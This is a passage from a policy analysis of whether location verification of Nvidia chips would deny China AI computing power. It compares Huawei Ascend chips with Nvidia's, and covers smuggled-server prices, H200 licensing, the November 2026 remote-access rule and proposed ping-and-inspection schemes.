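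The number of transceivers is a problem because even a low failure rate would mean frequent failures. If one in a hundred failed each year (an invented rate), a CloudMatrix would lose one about every five days, and a cluster of 42 such systems, with about 16,000 chips, would lose about eight a day. A good network can route around most failures, but a training run that has to stop and restart from its last saved state can lose a lot of time. Huawei says it has cut daily training failures by 70 per cent but hasn't said how many there were before.

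The links are also slower. Each 910C can send 0.4 terabytes a second to the rest of its CloudMatrix, while a Blackwell chip can send 0.9 to the rest of its rack. Huawei's next system, due at the end of 2026, would connect up to 8,192 chips. At that size Huawei can no longer give every pair of chips a full-speed connection, so performance will depend on how well the software keeps heavy traffic between neighbouring chips. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best with Nvidia on large systems, but notes that Huawei doesn't publish the measurements needed to check how well the largest ones work.

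CloudMatrix makes Huawei's chips more useful together, but it doesn't reduce the number a buyer needs. A CloudMatrix system uses more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's NVL72 and provides less than twice the arithmetic throughput. It helps a company that has lost a shipment of smuggled servers only if Huawei has several chips to sell for each one lost.

### What the Horinger data centre shows

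Huawei runs one of its largest clusters at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI tracked its construction in satellite images and estimated each building's power capacity from its cooling towers. *Huawei Horinger* (2026) reports that the first building began operating in June 2025 and two more followed in May and August 2026. The site now holds Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs with a combined rating of 81,000 H100e. It cost an estimated $6.4 billion and has 170 megawatts of power for its computers.

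Horinger uses 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, compared with about 1.4 for a data centre of H100s and about 0.9 for one of B200s. For the same computing capacity, it therefore needs 1.5 times as much power as the H100 site and 2.4 times as much as the B200 site. The second ratio is close to what Patel and colleagues calculated for the CloudMatrix.

Horinger shows that Huawei can put more than 100,000 of its own chips to work at one site if it accepts the cost. A smuggler could match the rated computing power of all three buildings in a small space, with about 35,000 B300s in 4,400 servers. The chips that Nvidia's auditors could not find at Megaspeed in late 2025 had a higher total rating, about 111,000 H100e.

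The newest Ascends don't seem to need less power. Epoch AI expects another building to open in early 2028 with room for 100,000 950DTs, and assumes Huawei will install about three-quarters of that number. Its power projections imply about 1.8 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of the server and network. A B200 needs about 2 kilowatts on the same basis.

This is hard to reconcile with Cunningham's estimate that a 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as a GB300. If it takes three 950DTs to replace one GB300, and each needs nearly as much power as a GB300, the energy per token should be well over twice as high. The building may have more electrical capacity than the chips need, or Cunningham's model may overstate the 950DT's efficiency. Nobody outside Huawei has published a measurement that would resolve the discrepancy.

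### CUDA, CANN and what porting involves

CUDA is the software that lets programmers use Nvidia's chips for general computation. It includes a programming language based on C++, compilers that translate programs into instructions for the chip, and libraries of ready-made routines. Nvidia has been improving it since 2007. Huawei's counterpart for Ascend chips is CANN, which appeared more than a decade later. Blablová and Rahman report that developers find CANN unstable, poorly documented and prone to crashes.

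Most AI researchers write in a framework such as PyTorch and never write CUDA themselves. The framework runs each operation using a kernel, a small program tuned for one type of chip. A model that uses only common operations can move to Ascend fairly easily, because Huawei has already written kernels for those. Leading models tend to use new operations, so engineers have to write a kernel for each one that suits Ascend's circuits and memory, check that it gives the same numerical results, and then work out again how to divide the model among the chips. Huawei has sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help with this work.

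The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) provides the best public measurement of what porting achieves. The institute's engineers trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Ascend 910Cs in a CloudMatrix. With the openly available training recipe, utilisation, the share of the chips' peak arithmetic that went into useful calculations for the model, was 11.67 per cent. It rose to 34.22 per cent after the engineers divided the work differently, moved some of it to ordinary processors and rewrote the slowest kernels.

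Better software let the same hardware do almost three times as much work. Before the changes, the chips spent 52 per cent of their working time communicating. The kernels for ordinary matrix multiplication already kept the relevant circuits over 90 per cent busy. The main problem in computation was DeepSeek's new method of sparse attention, which picks out the relevant parts of a long text. It took about a quarter of the computing time and left most of the arithmetic circuits idle. Any developer that invents a new architecture is likely to have the same problem on Ascend.

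Huawei reported about 30 per cent of peak for its Pangu Ultra model on roughly 6,000 Ascends, so a well-tuned run seems to reach around a third. Cunningham's ratio of eight to ten Ascends per GB300 for training assumes roughly this level of tuning. At 11.67 per cent, a company would need more than 20 Ascends to replace one GB300. A university or start-up would therefore need many more Ascends per Nvidia chip than a company that Huawei sends engineers to help.

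Software makes a large difference on Nvidia's chips too. Epoch AI cites a test in which a rack of GB300s generated 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another. Any single estimate of how many Chinese chips match one Nvidia chip at inference could therefore be wrong by a large factor if either chip ran badly chosen software.

CANN's disadvantage may not last as long as CUDA's head start suggests. The 950 supports CUDA's style of parallel programming, which earlier Ascends did not, so Nvidia code should be easier to adapt. The Shenzhen engineers also built an AI agent, AuraKernel, to optimise Ascend kernels. AI agents are well suited to writing kernels because a computer can check both the result and the speed. Each improvement makes porting easier for the next developer.

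### Which models Ascend chips have trained and served

In 2025 DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a single run, even with Huawei's engineers on site. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* lists the reported causes as unstable performance, slow links between chips and gaps in Huawei's CANN software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference.

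DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to its next model, V4, but withheld it from American chipmakers. Reuters journalist Eduardo Baptista reported that, hours after the preview came out on 24 April 2026, Huawei announced that its Ascend systems fully supported V4 and had been used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller of the two versions. DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips. An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration has said that DeepSeek trained V4 in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips, which could only have got there by diversion.

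"Part of the training" could mean some or all of pre-training or post-training. In pre-training, a model learns from trillions of tokens of text. This stage takes most of the computing power in a final training run and requires the whole cluster to work in sync. Post-training then refines the model with examples and reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model spends most of its time generating answers for a program to score, much like the work of serving users.

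DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes a kernel that overlaps computation with communication between chips. DeepSeek tested it on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware and measured speed-ups of 1.5 to 1.73 times in general inference, and nearly two times in jobs such as generating answers for reinforcement learning. It released only the version for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. For other kernels, its engineers checked results against hand-written CUDA code. This is consistent with DeepSeek developing on Nvidia chips and then extending some of its work to Huawei's Ascend chips. Cunningham concludes that Ascends could plausibly have done much of V4's post-training, but that nothing public shows they did the pre-training.

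The Shenzhen project also trained DeepSeek's finished model further rather than pre-training one from scratch. It updated every parameter to make the model better at planning problems such as scheduling and transport. The cluster had at least 1,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware. This kind of training is harder than inference and a real advance on the R2 failure, but the job was much smaller than the model's original training run, which used more than 32 trillion tokens.

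The strongest evidence that Chinese chips can pre-train a large model comes from Meituan, a food-delivery company. It says that it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips without once having to return to an earlier saved state. Meituan did not name the chip but said it had less than 80 gigabytes of memory, which points to something like the Ascend 910B. LongCat uses only about 48 billion of its parameters for each token, and Cunningham estimates the total at about 10²⁵ operations:

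6 × 48 billion parameters × 35 trillion tokens ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵

At 30 per cent utilisation, and allowing for interruptions, 50,000 chips of that type would need about 33 days. Cunningham finds the account plausible, although Meituan published neither the duration nor the utilisation. LongCat scores well below the leading models on independent benchmarks, at about the level of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

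LongCat shows that Chinese chips can train models as well as run them. Domestic supply should therefore count toward the total for training too, but each chip should count for much less than an Nvidia chip. For a run the size of Kimi K3, a larger Chinese model, Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would take about 49 days, while 50,000 GB300s could in theory finish in five. At those rates, a developer replacing 5,000 diverted GB300s in such a run would have to obtain about 50,000 of Huawei's best chips and keep them all working together.

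### What a few thousand chips mean to DeepSeek

In a leaked transcript of a July 2026 question-and-answer session with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly put the company's allocation of Huawei chips at about 16,000 and said they were equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Cunningham finds this four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference but too generous to Huawei for training.

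DeepSeek could keep its service running on the 16,000 chips, without smuggled ones. Cunningham estimates that the 16,000 could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if most of the traffic went to V4-Flash, or 3 to 5 trillion if all of it went to the larger V4-Pro. He estimates demand for DeepSeek's paid services at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day.

It could still use them for training. Suppose DeepSeek obtained 4,000 diverted B300s, which would fill 500 servers, and had no other Nvidia chips.

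| Job | What 16,000 Ascends equal in B300s | Capacity after adding 4,000 B300s |
|---|---|---|
| Serving users, at 3 to 5 Ascends per B300 | 3,200 to 5,300 | about double |
| Training, at 8 to 10 Ascends per B300 | 1,600 to 2,000 | 3 to 3.5 times as much |

Those 4,000 B300s would have a combined rating of 9,200 H100e, about 2 per cent of the diversion estimated for 2026. If DeepSeek, one of China's best laboratories, had no other Nvidia chips, the B300s would at least triple the computing power it could use for training. It probably owns thousands already, so the real increase would be smaller. But any developer that depends on Ascends would need another 32,000 to 40,000 of them to replace 4,000 lost B300s in training, and only 12,000 to 20,000 to replace them in serving users.

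### Diverted and Huawei chips compared by job

The same exchange rates can correct the national comparison. If the suspected diversion in 2026, 500,000 H100e, were all B300s, it would be about 217,000 chips. Huawei's estimated output for the year, 1.5 million chips, has 1.8 times their total rated arithmetic speed and about 2.2 times their total memory speed. The memory ratio would be higher if all of Huawei's chips were 950DTs, but half are 950PRs, which have slow memory.

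For training, by contrast, Huawei's entire output would provide less capacity than the smuggled chips. At eight to ten Ascends per B300, it would be equivalent to 150,000 to 190,000 B300s. Even this overstates Huawei's capacity, because the ratio is for its better chips and assumes that buyers tune their software well. But if only half of the suspicious shipments reached China, Huawei's chips would provide about 1.4 to 1.7 times as much training capacity as the smuggled ones.

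H100e totals therefore understate the training capacity that location verification could deny Chinese developers and somewhat overstate the text-generation capacity it could deny them. The claim that a larger number of Chinese chips can do the same work is roughly right for serving users. But training leading models would take so many more Chinese chips that a full year of Huawei's output might not make up for the loss of the diverted Nvidia chips.

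### What buyers pay for diverted servers

The price of smuggled servers rose about fivefold in 2026, when it should have fallen if Chinese chips were making smuggled ones unnecessary. According to Reuters, a server with eight B300s costs about $550,000 in the United States, up from $500,000 in late 2025. In China it cost about 4 million yuan in late 2025, only slightly more than in the United States.

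*倒卖B300* (财经杂志, 2026), an investigation by a Chinese business magazine, tracked prices in Shenzhen from April to October. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) and *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) give prices for late November and early December. The table converts yuan at 6.7 to the dollar.

| Date | Asking price in China | Multiple of the American price |
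|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | about $0.6 million | 1.2 |
| April 2026 | $0.8–1.0 million | 1.5–1.9 |
| September 2026 | over $2.2 million | 4 |
| 10 October 2026 | over $2.5 million | 4.6 |
| Late November 2026 | up to $3.4 million | 5–6 |
| Early December 2026 | $3.0 million | 5.5 |

Sellers ask these prices for machines that Nvidia refuses to service, in a market full of fraud. One middleman told 财经杂志 that he had spent nearly two months in Shenzhen without completing a sale, and that most of the people he met were other middlemen. Sellers also break contracts. A seller who had promised a server for 7 million yuan could pay the buyer a 30 per cent penalty, sell it to someone else for over 13 million and still make over 3 million more than under the original contract.

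These are asking prices, and some may be speculative. 方 reports that Shenzhen resellers had run out of B300 servers by December, so few buyers may have paid $3 million. But several other pieces of evidence are consistent with high prices in China. The rent for a B300 in China rose by almost 10 per cent in the weeks after the remote-access rule of 16 November, while in the United States it fell by about 7 per cent. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that sellers outside China were offering thousands of B300s that they had meant for data centres with Chinese customers.

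Diverted Nvidia chips could be expensive because they are much better than the alternatives or because there aren't enough alternatives. The prices of old Nvidia servers suggest that general scarcity, with buyers bidding for any working chip, explains a good part of the high price. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James 2026) reports that servers with A100s, a five-year-old model, tripled in price to as much as $82,000. If such a server holds eight chips, that top price is about $33,000 per H100e, less than the $40,000 implied by Epoch AI's guess for a 950DT. In April, when B300 servers were approaching $1 million, some of China's largest technology companies were also scrambling for Huawei chips, according to Semafor.

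At $3 million a server, each B300 costs $375,000, almost as much as nineteen 950DTs at the assumed price of $20,000 each. Yet even for training, the estimates that assume well-tuned software put one B300 as equal to at most ten 950DTs. The most likely reason buyers pay this much is that they can't get enough 950DTs at anything like $20,000, since Huawei has admitted that it can't keep up with demand.

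A more useful comparison includes the full cost of installing Huawei's chips. Epoch AI's projections for the next building at Horinger imply about $67,000 per 950DT, including servers, network and building. One smuggled B300 therefore costs as much as five or six installed 950DTs. A company needs fewer 950DTs than that to replace a B300 for serving users, but more to replace it for training. A buyer who could get both would do best to serve users on Huawei chips and buy smuggled B300s only for training. According to Blablová and Rahman, ByteDance and Tencent were already planning in 2025 to divide their Huawei and Nvidia chips this way.

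## Where buyers turn when a diverted chip is blocked

A buyer who loses a smuggled Nvidia server can try to buy Chinese chips, buy Nvidia chips under licence, or rent Nvidia chips abroad. The replacement rate, r, depends on how many additional chips these sources can provide, how soon, and at what price.

### Chinese chips while every one is sold

As long as Huawei cannot fill all its orders, a blocked buyer who gets Ascends is mostly getting chips that would have gone to other Chinese buyers, so r stays close to zero. It may be slightly above zero, because higher prices can increase production a little.

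A simple supply-and-demand calculation shows how much. When verification removes chips from the market, the price of the rest rises until extra supply and reduced demand together close the gap. If the extra supply can only come from Chinese designers, the fraction it closes is

r = (a × D) ÷ (a × D + b × T)

*D* is domestic supply and *T* is the total supply China would have had without verification. When the price rises by 1%, Chinese designers raise output by *a*% and buyers cut their purchases by *b*%. In 2026, *D* is about 1.1 million H100e and *T* about 1.64 million, leaving out rented chips. Nobody has measured *a* or *b*, so the table sets *b* to 1 and tries several values of *a*.

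| a | What it would mean | r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Factories can't make any more chips | 0 |
| 0.1 | Higher prices bring out a few more | 6% |
| 1 | Output rises in proportion to price | 40% |
| 5 | Factories have idle lines or unsold stock | 77% |

Doubling Chinese output has little effect on r if the new factories are as busy as the old ones. When a is 0.1, r rises only from 6 to 7 per cent. But once factories have spare capacity, r can rise steeply even if annual output has stopped growing.

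In 2026, *a* is probably very low over periods shorter than six months, because Huawei can't quickly get more high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Beijing's policies also help keep Huawei's order books full. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argued in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) that China would create artificial demand for Huawei, for example by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure.

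Shorter delivery times or falling prices for old Nvidia servers would be signs that this is changing, but so far those prices have risen.

Measuring replacement in H100e also overstates how much training capacity buyers recover. If they replaced 40 per cent of the blocked computing power with Ascend chips, they would recover only about 20 per cent of the lost training capacity, because Ascends train models at about half their rated speed.

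### The H200 rule and how many chips arrived

Nvidia's H200 is a much closer substitute for a smuggled B300. It runs the same software, and two or three of them can match a B300's speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

The January 2026 rule allows H200 sales to China up to half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this cap would permit between 787,000 and one million chips. Each Chinese company can be licensed for up to 100,000, according to James.

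Nvidia had enough chips to fill most of the cap. IFP estimates that Nvidia had about 950,000 H200s in March, with 700,000 left over from 2025 and 250,000 newly made for China, assuming it had sold none of them by then. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million by January.

The rule's requirement to protect American customers would probably restrict new production more than sales of chips already in stock. IFP found only weak evidence that American customers wanted the existing H200s at current prices. Sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025.

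New H200s would compete with the better B200 for memory, because both chips use the same memory stacks. IFP calculates that making 100,000 more H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s, which together have 1.7 times the computing power of those H200s. An exporter would have trouble certifying that the extra production did not affect American buyers. Legal supply could therefore grow quickly until the existing stock of H200s ran out, and only slowly after that.

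Beijing held up H200 sales for months. Chinese regulators had already banned purchases of the H20 and another reduced-capability Nvidia chip in autumn 2025. IFP expected such restrictions to be short-lived because Chinese factories could not meet demand. But in early March 2026, Nvidia stopped making H200s for China while it waited for import approvals, which Beijing later granted case by case. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

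American licensing seems to have been a smaller obstacle by July 2026. Li reported that month that more buyers had licences but deliveries were still negligible (*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that Jeffrey Kessler, head of BIS, pressed staff to approve sales faster.

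Most of the licensed chips also have to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

Deliveries increased in the autumn. IFP reports that Nvidia was offering H200s to Chinese buyers at $27,000 each. At that price, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October would be about 89,000 chips, roughly a tenth of what the cap allows. Grunewald's estimate of 40,000 on the mainland suggests that fewer than half of those chips reached the mainland.

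Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned the week before, announced the halt in licensed shipments on 17 November. Reuters reports that she did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) describes the new management as clearly more cautious about China.

Nvidia can be cautious without risking much revenue, because the licensed sales made up about 2 per cent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue it reported for the quarter.

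A blocked buyer therefore can't buy new licensed H200s in December 2026. This could change quickly, because Nvidia may still have hundreds of thousands of them in stock. If verification worsened the shortage in China, Beijing could approve more imports, but Washington would also have to keep issuing licences and Nvidia would have to resume shipping.

### Why open legal sales would matter more than Huawei

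Legal sales would undercut smugglers. Matching a B300's 8-bit arithmetic with H200s at $27,000 each costs about $61,000. The United States also collected a 25 per cent tariff on the chips by routing them through American territory, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). If the tariff is added to that price, the total is about $76,000.

In early December, smugglers were asking about $375,000 for each B300 in a server. Legal H200s would cost less than half as much, even if servers and networking doubled their cost. Some buyers would still want Blackwell chips like the B300 for their speed or 4-bit arithmetic, but far fewer would pay smugglers' prices.

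One million H200s would reduce diversion's share of China's new computing power about as much as doubling China's chip output would. If diversion stayed at 500,000 H100e, its 2026 share would fall from about 30 per cent to 19 per cent with the H200s, or to 18 per cent with twice as many Chinese chips.

But diversion would probably not stay at 500,000 if anyone could legally buy an H200. Legal sales would lower S by reducing demand for smuggled chips, and raise r by giving blocked buyers an alternative. Huawei's growth has a smaller effect on both as long as the company sells every chip it makes.

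IFP estimated that one million H200s would be about four times what China could manufacture in 2026. That implies Chinese output of roughly 250,000 H100e, close to the estimates that count only chips with Chinese HBM. Chinese designers will probably supply 1.1 million H100e if chips with foreign parts and slower memory are included, and the H200s would add about 90 per cent to that. The H200s would still provide twice as much computing power as smugglers are likely to bring in.

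In its 2025 report, IFP compared legal sales with smuggling by estimating how much more new computing power the United States would get than China in 2026. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 31 times as much as China. If smugglers took 4 per cent of American chips, the ratio would fall to about 11. If Washington approved sales of the B30A to China, where Nvidia planned to sell this half-sized Blackwell chip, the ratio would fall to 4 or less.

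Those ratios were based on assumed Chinese output much lower than what Huawei has since achieved. The table below roughly updates them using Epoch AI's figures for 2026. It counts only Nvidia's chips on the American side and keeps IFP's assumption that American customers get three-quarters of the chips that China does not get.

| New American computing power as a multiple of China's | With 500,000 H100e smuggled | With no smuggling |
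|---|---|---|
| 40,000 H200s reach China | 10 | 15 |
| One million H200s reach China | 6 | 8 |

Ending smuggling would raise the ratio from 10 to 15, a much smaller gain than the rise from 11 to 31 in IFP's figures. Most of the difference comes from higher Chinese output, which supports the argument that verification is losing value when the goal is a large American lead.

The lower row matters more for policy. If the United States sold one million H200s and stopped every smuggled chip, its lead would still be smaller than it is now with smuggling. Legal sales on that scale would therefore reduce the lead by more than location verification could restore.

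### Renting the same chip abroad

Until November 2026, renting was probably the easiest way to replace a blocked chip. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore rent Blackwell chips it was not allowed to buy.

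King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that about 9 million H100e of American AI chips were available to rent. That is what remained of the roughly 20 million H100e sold between 2022 and 2025 after she subtracted sales to China, sales to companies that don't rent out chips, and the computing power that leading American laboratories use.

That is an upper limit on what China could be renting. Her lower limit, based on reported deals, is 670,000 H100e, and she thinks the true figure is probably near it. ChinaTalk's estimate is about one million.

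Renting is a very different alternative from Huawei because the rental market is so large. If verification stopped 200,000 H100e of diverted chips and buyers rented that much instead, they would need about 2 per cent of the world's rentable supply. They might have to outbid other customers, because cloud companies have few idle chips. IFP found that the median on-demand price of an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to $4.00 a year later. But the customers they outbid would usually be outside China, so China's total computing power would rise.

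Renting also looks cheap compared with smugglers' latest prices. At $4.00 an hour, renting an H200 costs about $35,000 a year, and renting enough H200s to match a B300's speed at 8-bit arithmetic costs about $79,000 a year. A company could rent that much computing power for almost five years, electricity included, for the $375,000 that a smuggled B300 costs.

A Chinese buyer may even end up renting the same chips that were blocked. Suppose a distributor in Malaysia plans to send 1,000 B300s to China but decides that location checks make this too risky. The distributor could install them in a Malaysian data centre and rent them to the same Chinese customer. Every chip would pass its location check, and although verification would have prevented the smuggling, the customer would lose little or no computing power.

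Not every buyer would accept renting instead. Smuggling tripled in 2025, even though Chinese companies could rent American chips freely at the time, so some of them must have had reasons to want the hardware in China. They may have wanted to keep their data there, or they may have feared, with good reason as it turned out, that Washington would one day cut off their access.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

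BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced chips, or to transfer them abroad, if the supplier knows that they will go to a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to a "significant volume" of computing power. It also covers companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule doesn't ban cloud services directly. It took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after the Commerce Department filed it.

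BIS sets the threshold at 12 million points of total processing performance, the measure it uses for export licences. That is about 760 H100s or 220 B300s. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share work as one system, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An operator can't avoid it by dividing a large cluster among connected buildings.

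The rule also applies to chips already abroad. If a data centre starts renting to Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if the chips arrived for another purpose. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. BIS reviews applications case by case, so some of these rentals may continue legally.

Several openings remain:

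- Chinese companies can still rent below the threshold. Replacing 100,000 H100e that way would take more than 130 separate data centres, which might work for serving users but would be useless for one large training run.
- Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, are exempt. An operator might describe other work as recommendation.
- The licence requirement covers exports and transfers abroad, so it appears not to apply to chips that stay in American data centres.

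BIS will have to rely heavily on the companies involved to enforce the rule. Exporters and data centres must investigate who their customers are and whether they have indirect Chinese owners, but a shell company that can hide its owners from a chip seller may be able to hide them from a cloud provider too. A data centre that misses the February deadline faces "future export restrictions", which are a serious threat only if it plans to buy more American chips. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals are open to challenge.

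BIS can also put pressure on governments. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower status in the export-control system. Malaysia would have more to lose from those measures than a single data centre would.

If the rule works, it makes location verification more valuable. For example, if verification stops 200,000 H100e of diverted chips and buyers can rent freely to replace 70 per cent of them, China loses 60,000 H100e. If the rule cuts replacement to 20 per cent, China loses 160,000 H100e, more than two and a half times as much, with the same landmark servers and inspectors.

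Closing the rental route may also increase attempted smuggling. If Chinese companies tried to smuggle in enough chips to replace only a tenth of the roughly one million H100e they were renting, attempted diversion would rise by about 100,000 H100e, a fifth of its estimated volume in 2026. Resellers are now offering B300s because the data centres meant to receive them had Chinese customers. These chips are obvious candidates for smuggling and for location checks.

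Location checks could also help BIS apply the rental rule, because it needs to know which chips are in a data centre to judge whether the centre is over the threshold. BIS would still need customer records as well.

### A range for the replacement rate

The ranges below are the author's own judgements, not published estimates. They cover the first year after verification begins and measure replacement in rated computing power. For illustration, the last column assumes that verification stops 40 per cent of the diversion estimated for 2026, or 200,000 H100e.

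| Policy | Chinese chips | Licensed imports | Rented chips | Replacement rate | Denied compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No H200 shipments, rental rule enforced | 0–10% | 0–5% | 5–20% | 5–35% | 130,000–190,000 |
| No H200 shipments, rental rule mostly ignored | 0–10% | 0–5% | 35–65% | 35–80% | 40,000–130,000 |
| H200 sales open, rental rule enforced | 0–5% | 45–70% | 5–15% | 50–90% | 20,000–100,000 |

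Chinese chips contribute little in every row because of the memory shortage. Open H200 sales would reduce their contribution slightly, since cheaper Nvidia chips would weaken the incentive to produce more Ascends. If Chinese factories had spare capacity, the 0–10 per cent in the first row could rise to 40 per cent or more, and enforcing the rental rule would no longer keep r low.

The range for rented chips is widest when operators ignore the rental rule. Buyers could then rent plenty of chips abroad, but those blocked by verification had chosen smuggled hardware when they could have rented. The upper end of the range assumes that most of them would settle for renting, and the lower end assumes that most want chips in China and would go without.

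Open H200 sales would reduce the value of verification by more than the last row shows, because that row holds the amount blocked at 200,000 H100e. If half of the smugglers' customers bought legal chips instead, verification would block only 100,000 H100e at the same prevention rate, and the compute denied would fall to between 10,000 and 50,000 H100e.

In December 2026, conditions are between the first two rows. Nvidia is not shipping H200s, but data centres with existing Chinese customers still have until February to obtain licences. BIS has not yet shown how many licences it will grant or what it will do to operators that never apply.

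## How much diversion verification would stop, and what it costs

The estimates of denied compute so far assume that location verification stops 40 per cent of diversion. The system Congress is considering would probably stop nearer 20 per cent, because it would not cover many of the chips smugglers buy and because noticing a missing chip achieves little until somebody acts. But the system would be cheap compared with the chips it kept out of China.

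### Why CSET prefers pings backed by inspections

CSET's September study, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares five ways of checking where a chip is: physical inspections, video inspections, mailing chips in for inspection, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, guessing a chip's location from the networks it connects to, and pings. CSET asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner that all the others fell short on security and that some were also not verifiable or accurate enough.

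IAPS rated similar methods in its 2026 paper on near-term verification and mostly agrees.

| Method | Meets all of CSET's criteria | Effectiveness according to IAPS |
|---|---|---|
| Pings | Yes | High |
| Physical inspection | Yes | High |
| Video inspection | No | Medium |
| Sending chips in for inspection | No | High |

The exception is asking owners to send chips in. IAPS has in mind short-notice requests for randomly chosen chips, which may be harder to cheat than an inspection the owner can prepare for.

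CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what pings and inspections would each cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. A companion piece from CSET concludes that the best system would combine pings with a small number of inspections.

An example with invented numbers shows why combining pings with inspections works. Suppose the system covers 2 million chips abroad, and smugglers have taken 100,000 of them. An inspector who picks a chip to check at random has a 5 per cent chance of picking a diverted one. Suppose also that 90 per cent of the diverted chips do not answer pings, nor do 5 per cent of the others, because they are broken, in storage or offline. That makes 185,000 silent chips, of which 90,000 are diverted. An inspector who checks only silent chips picks a diverted one almost half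 the time. The rest are false alarms, so pings alone would not be enough.

CSET wants a single body to know where every chip should be and to report any that is somewhere else. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. If each owner had to report its own missing chips, a shell company could choose not to report them.

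CSET also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence doesn't meet this recommendation, because Nvidia runs it and earns its money from the customers it checks.

Under CSET's proposal, companies could at first use any method that meets the four criteria. After a trial period, BIS could require the methods that worked best or keep letting companies choose. The June text of the Chip Security Act is looser because it would let the Commerce Department accept a company's periodic statement that it still controls its chips.

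### From a missing chip to a stopped shipment

CSET expects verification to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. Leads are useful for stopping later shipments, since they cannot bring back chips that are already in China.

Suppose a smuggling ring sends 1,000 chips to China every month for a year. The verification system flags the first batch as missing after one month, and investigators take another three months to find the supplier and cut it off. Four of the twelve batches get through. If the investigation takes a year, all twelve do. If the ring uses a new shell company for each batch, cutting off one company does not stop the shipments unless investigators reach the people behind it.

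Two large suppliers account for most of the alleged trade that Epoch AI counted, which is encouraging for verification. But large, long-running schemes are the easiest to discover, so the undiscovered trade may consist of smaller ones.

The quickest way to stop the next shipment is probably for the seller to refuse it. IAPS explains that Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what happens to chips once a reseller has them, unless they know that the reseller intends to divert them. But "red flags" oblige an exporter to inquire, and BIS does not let exporters deliberately avoid finding out. If a thousand chips stopped reporting their location soon after delivery, that would be an obvious red flag, and a seller who ignored it would risk prosecution even if the smuggler was out of reach.

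Foreign resellers are also subject to American export law. BIS can impose civil penalties on them by itself, but to arrest them the Justice Department must obtain an indictment and then an extradition, which is slow and depends on another government.

Inspections are also needed because location verification can raise false alarms, but smugglers have allegedly deceived inspectors. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say that one defendant posed as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm while inspectors looked at dummy servers. IAPS recommends that inspectors check company representatives' identities against a list submitted in advance and confirm that the servers work.

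Inspectors also need to know which chips to look for. BIS has records of what exporters shipped to a customer, but these do not show what the customer has now. Only data centres in one special programme have to keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. The central register that CSET recommends would give inspectors a list for every site.

CSIS asks whether technical controls can replace enforcement by institutions. Pings cannot, because an investigator has to follow up on every chip that does not respond. BIS has too few people even for its present work, and Transformer reports that the agency's lack of resources has made cracking down on smuggling almost impossible. The White House requested $313 million for BIS for the 2026 fiscal year, which IAPS urged Congress to approve, and $450 million for 2027. IAPS expects even the larger budget to be too small.

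### What smugglers stand to lose

Verification can also prevent diversion by deterring smugglers, but this depends on how much money they make. If a smuggler who gets caught loses only the server, the trade stops paying when the chance of getting caught exceeds

1 − (cost of the server ÷ its price in China)

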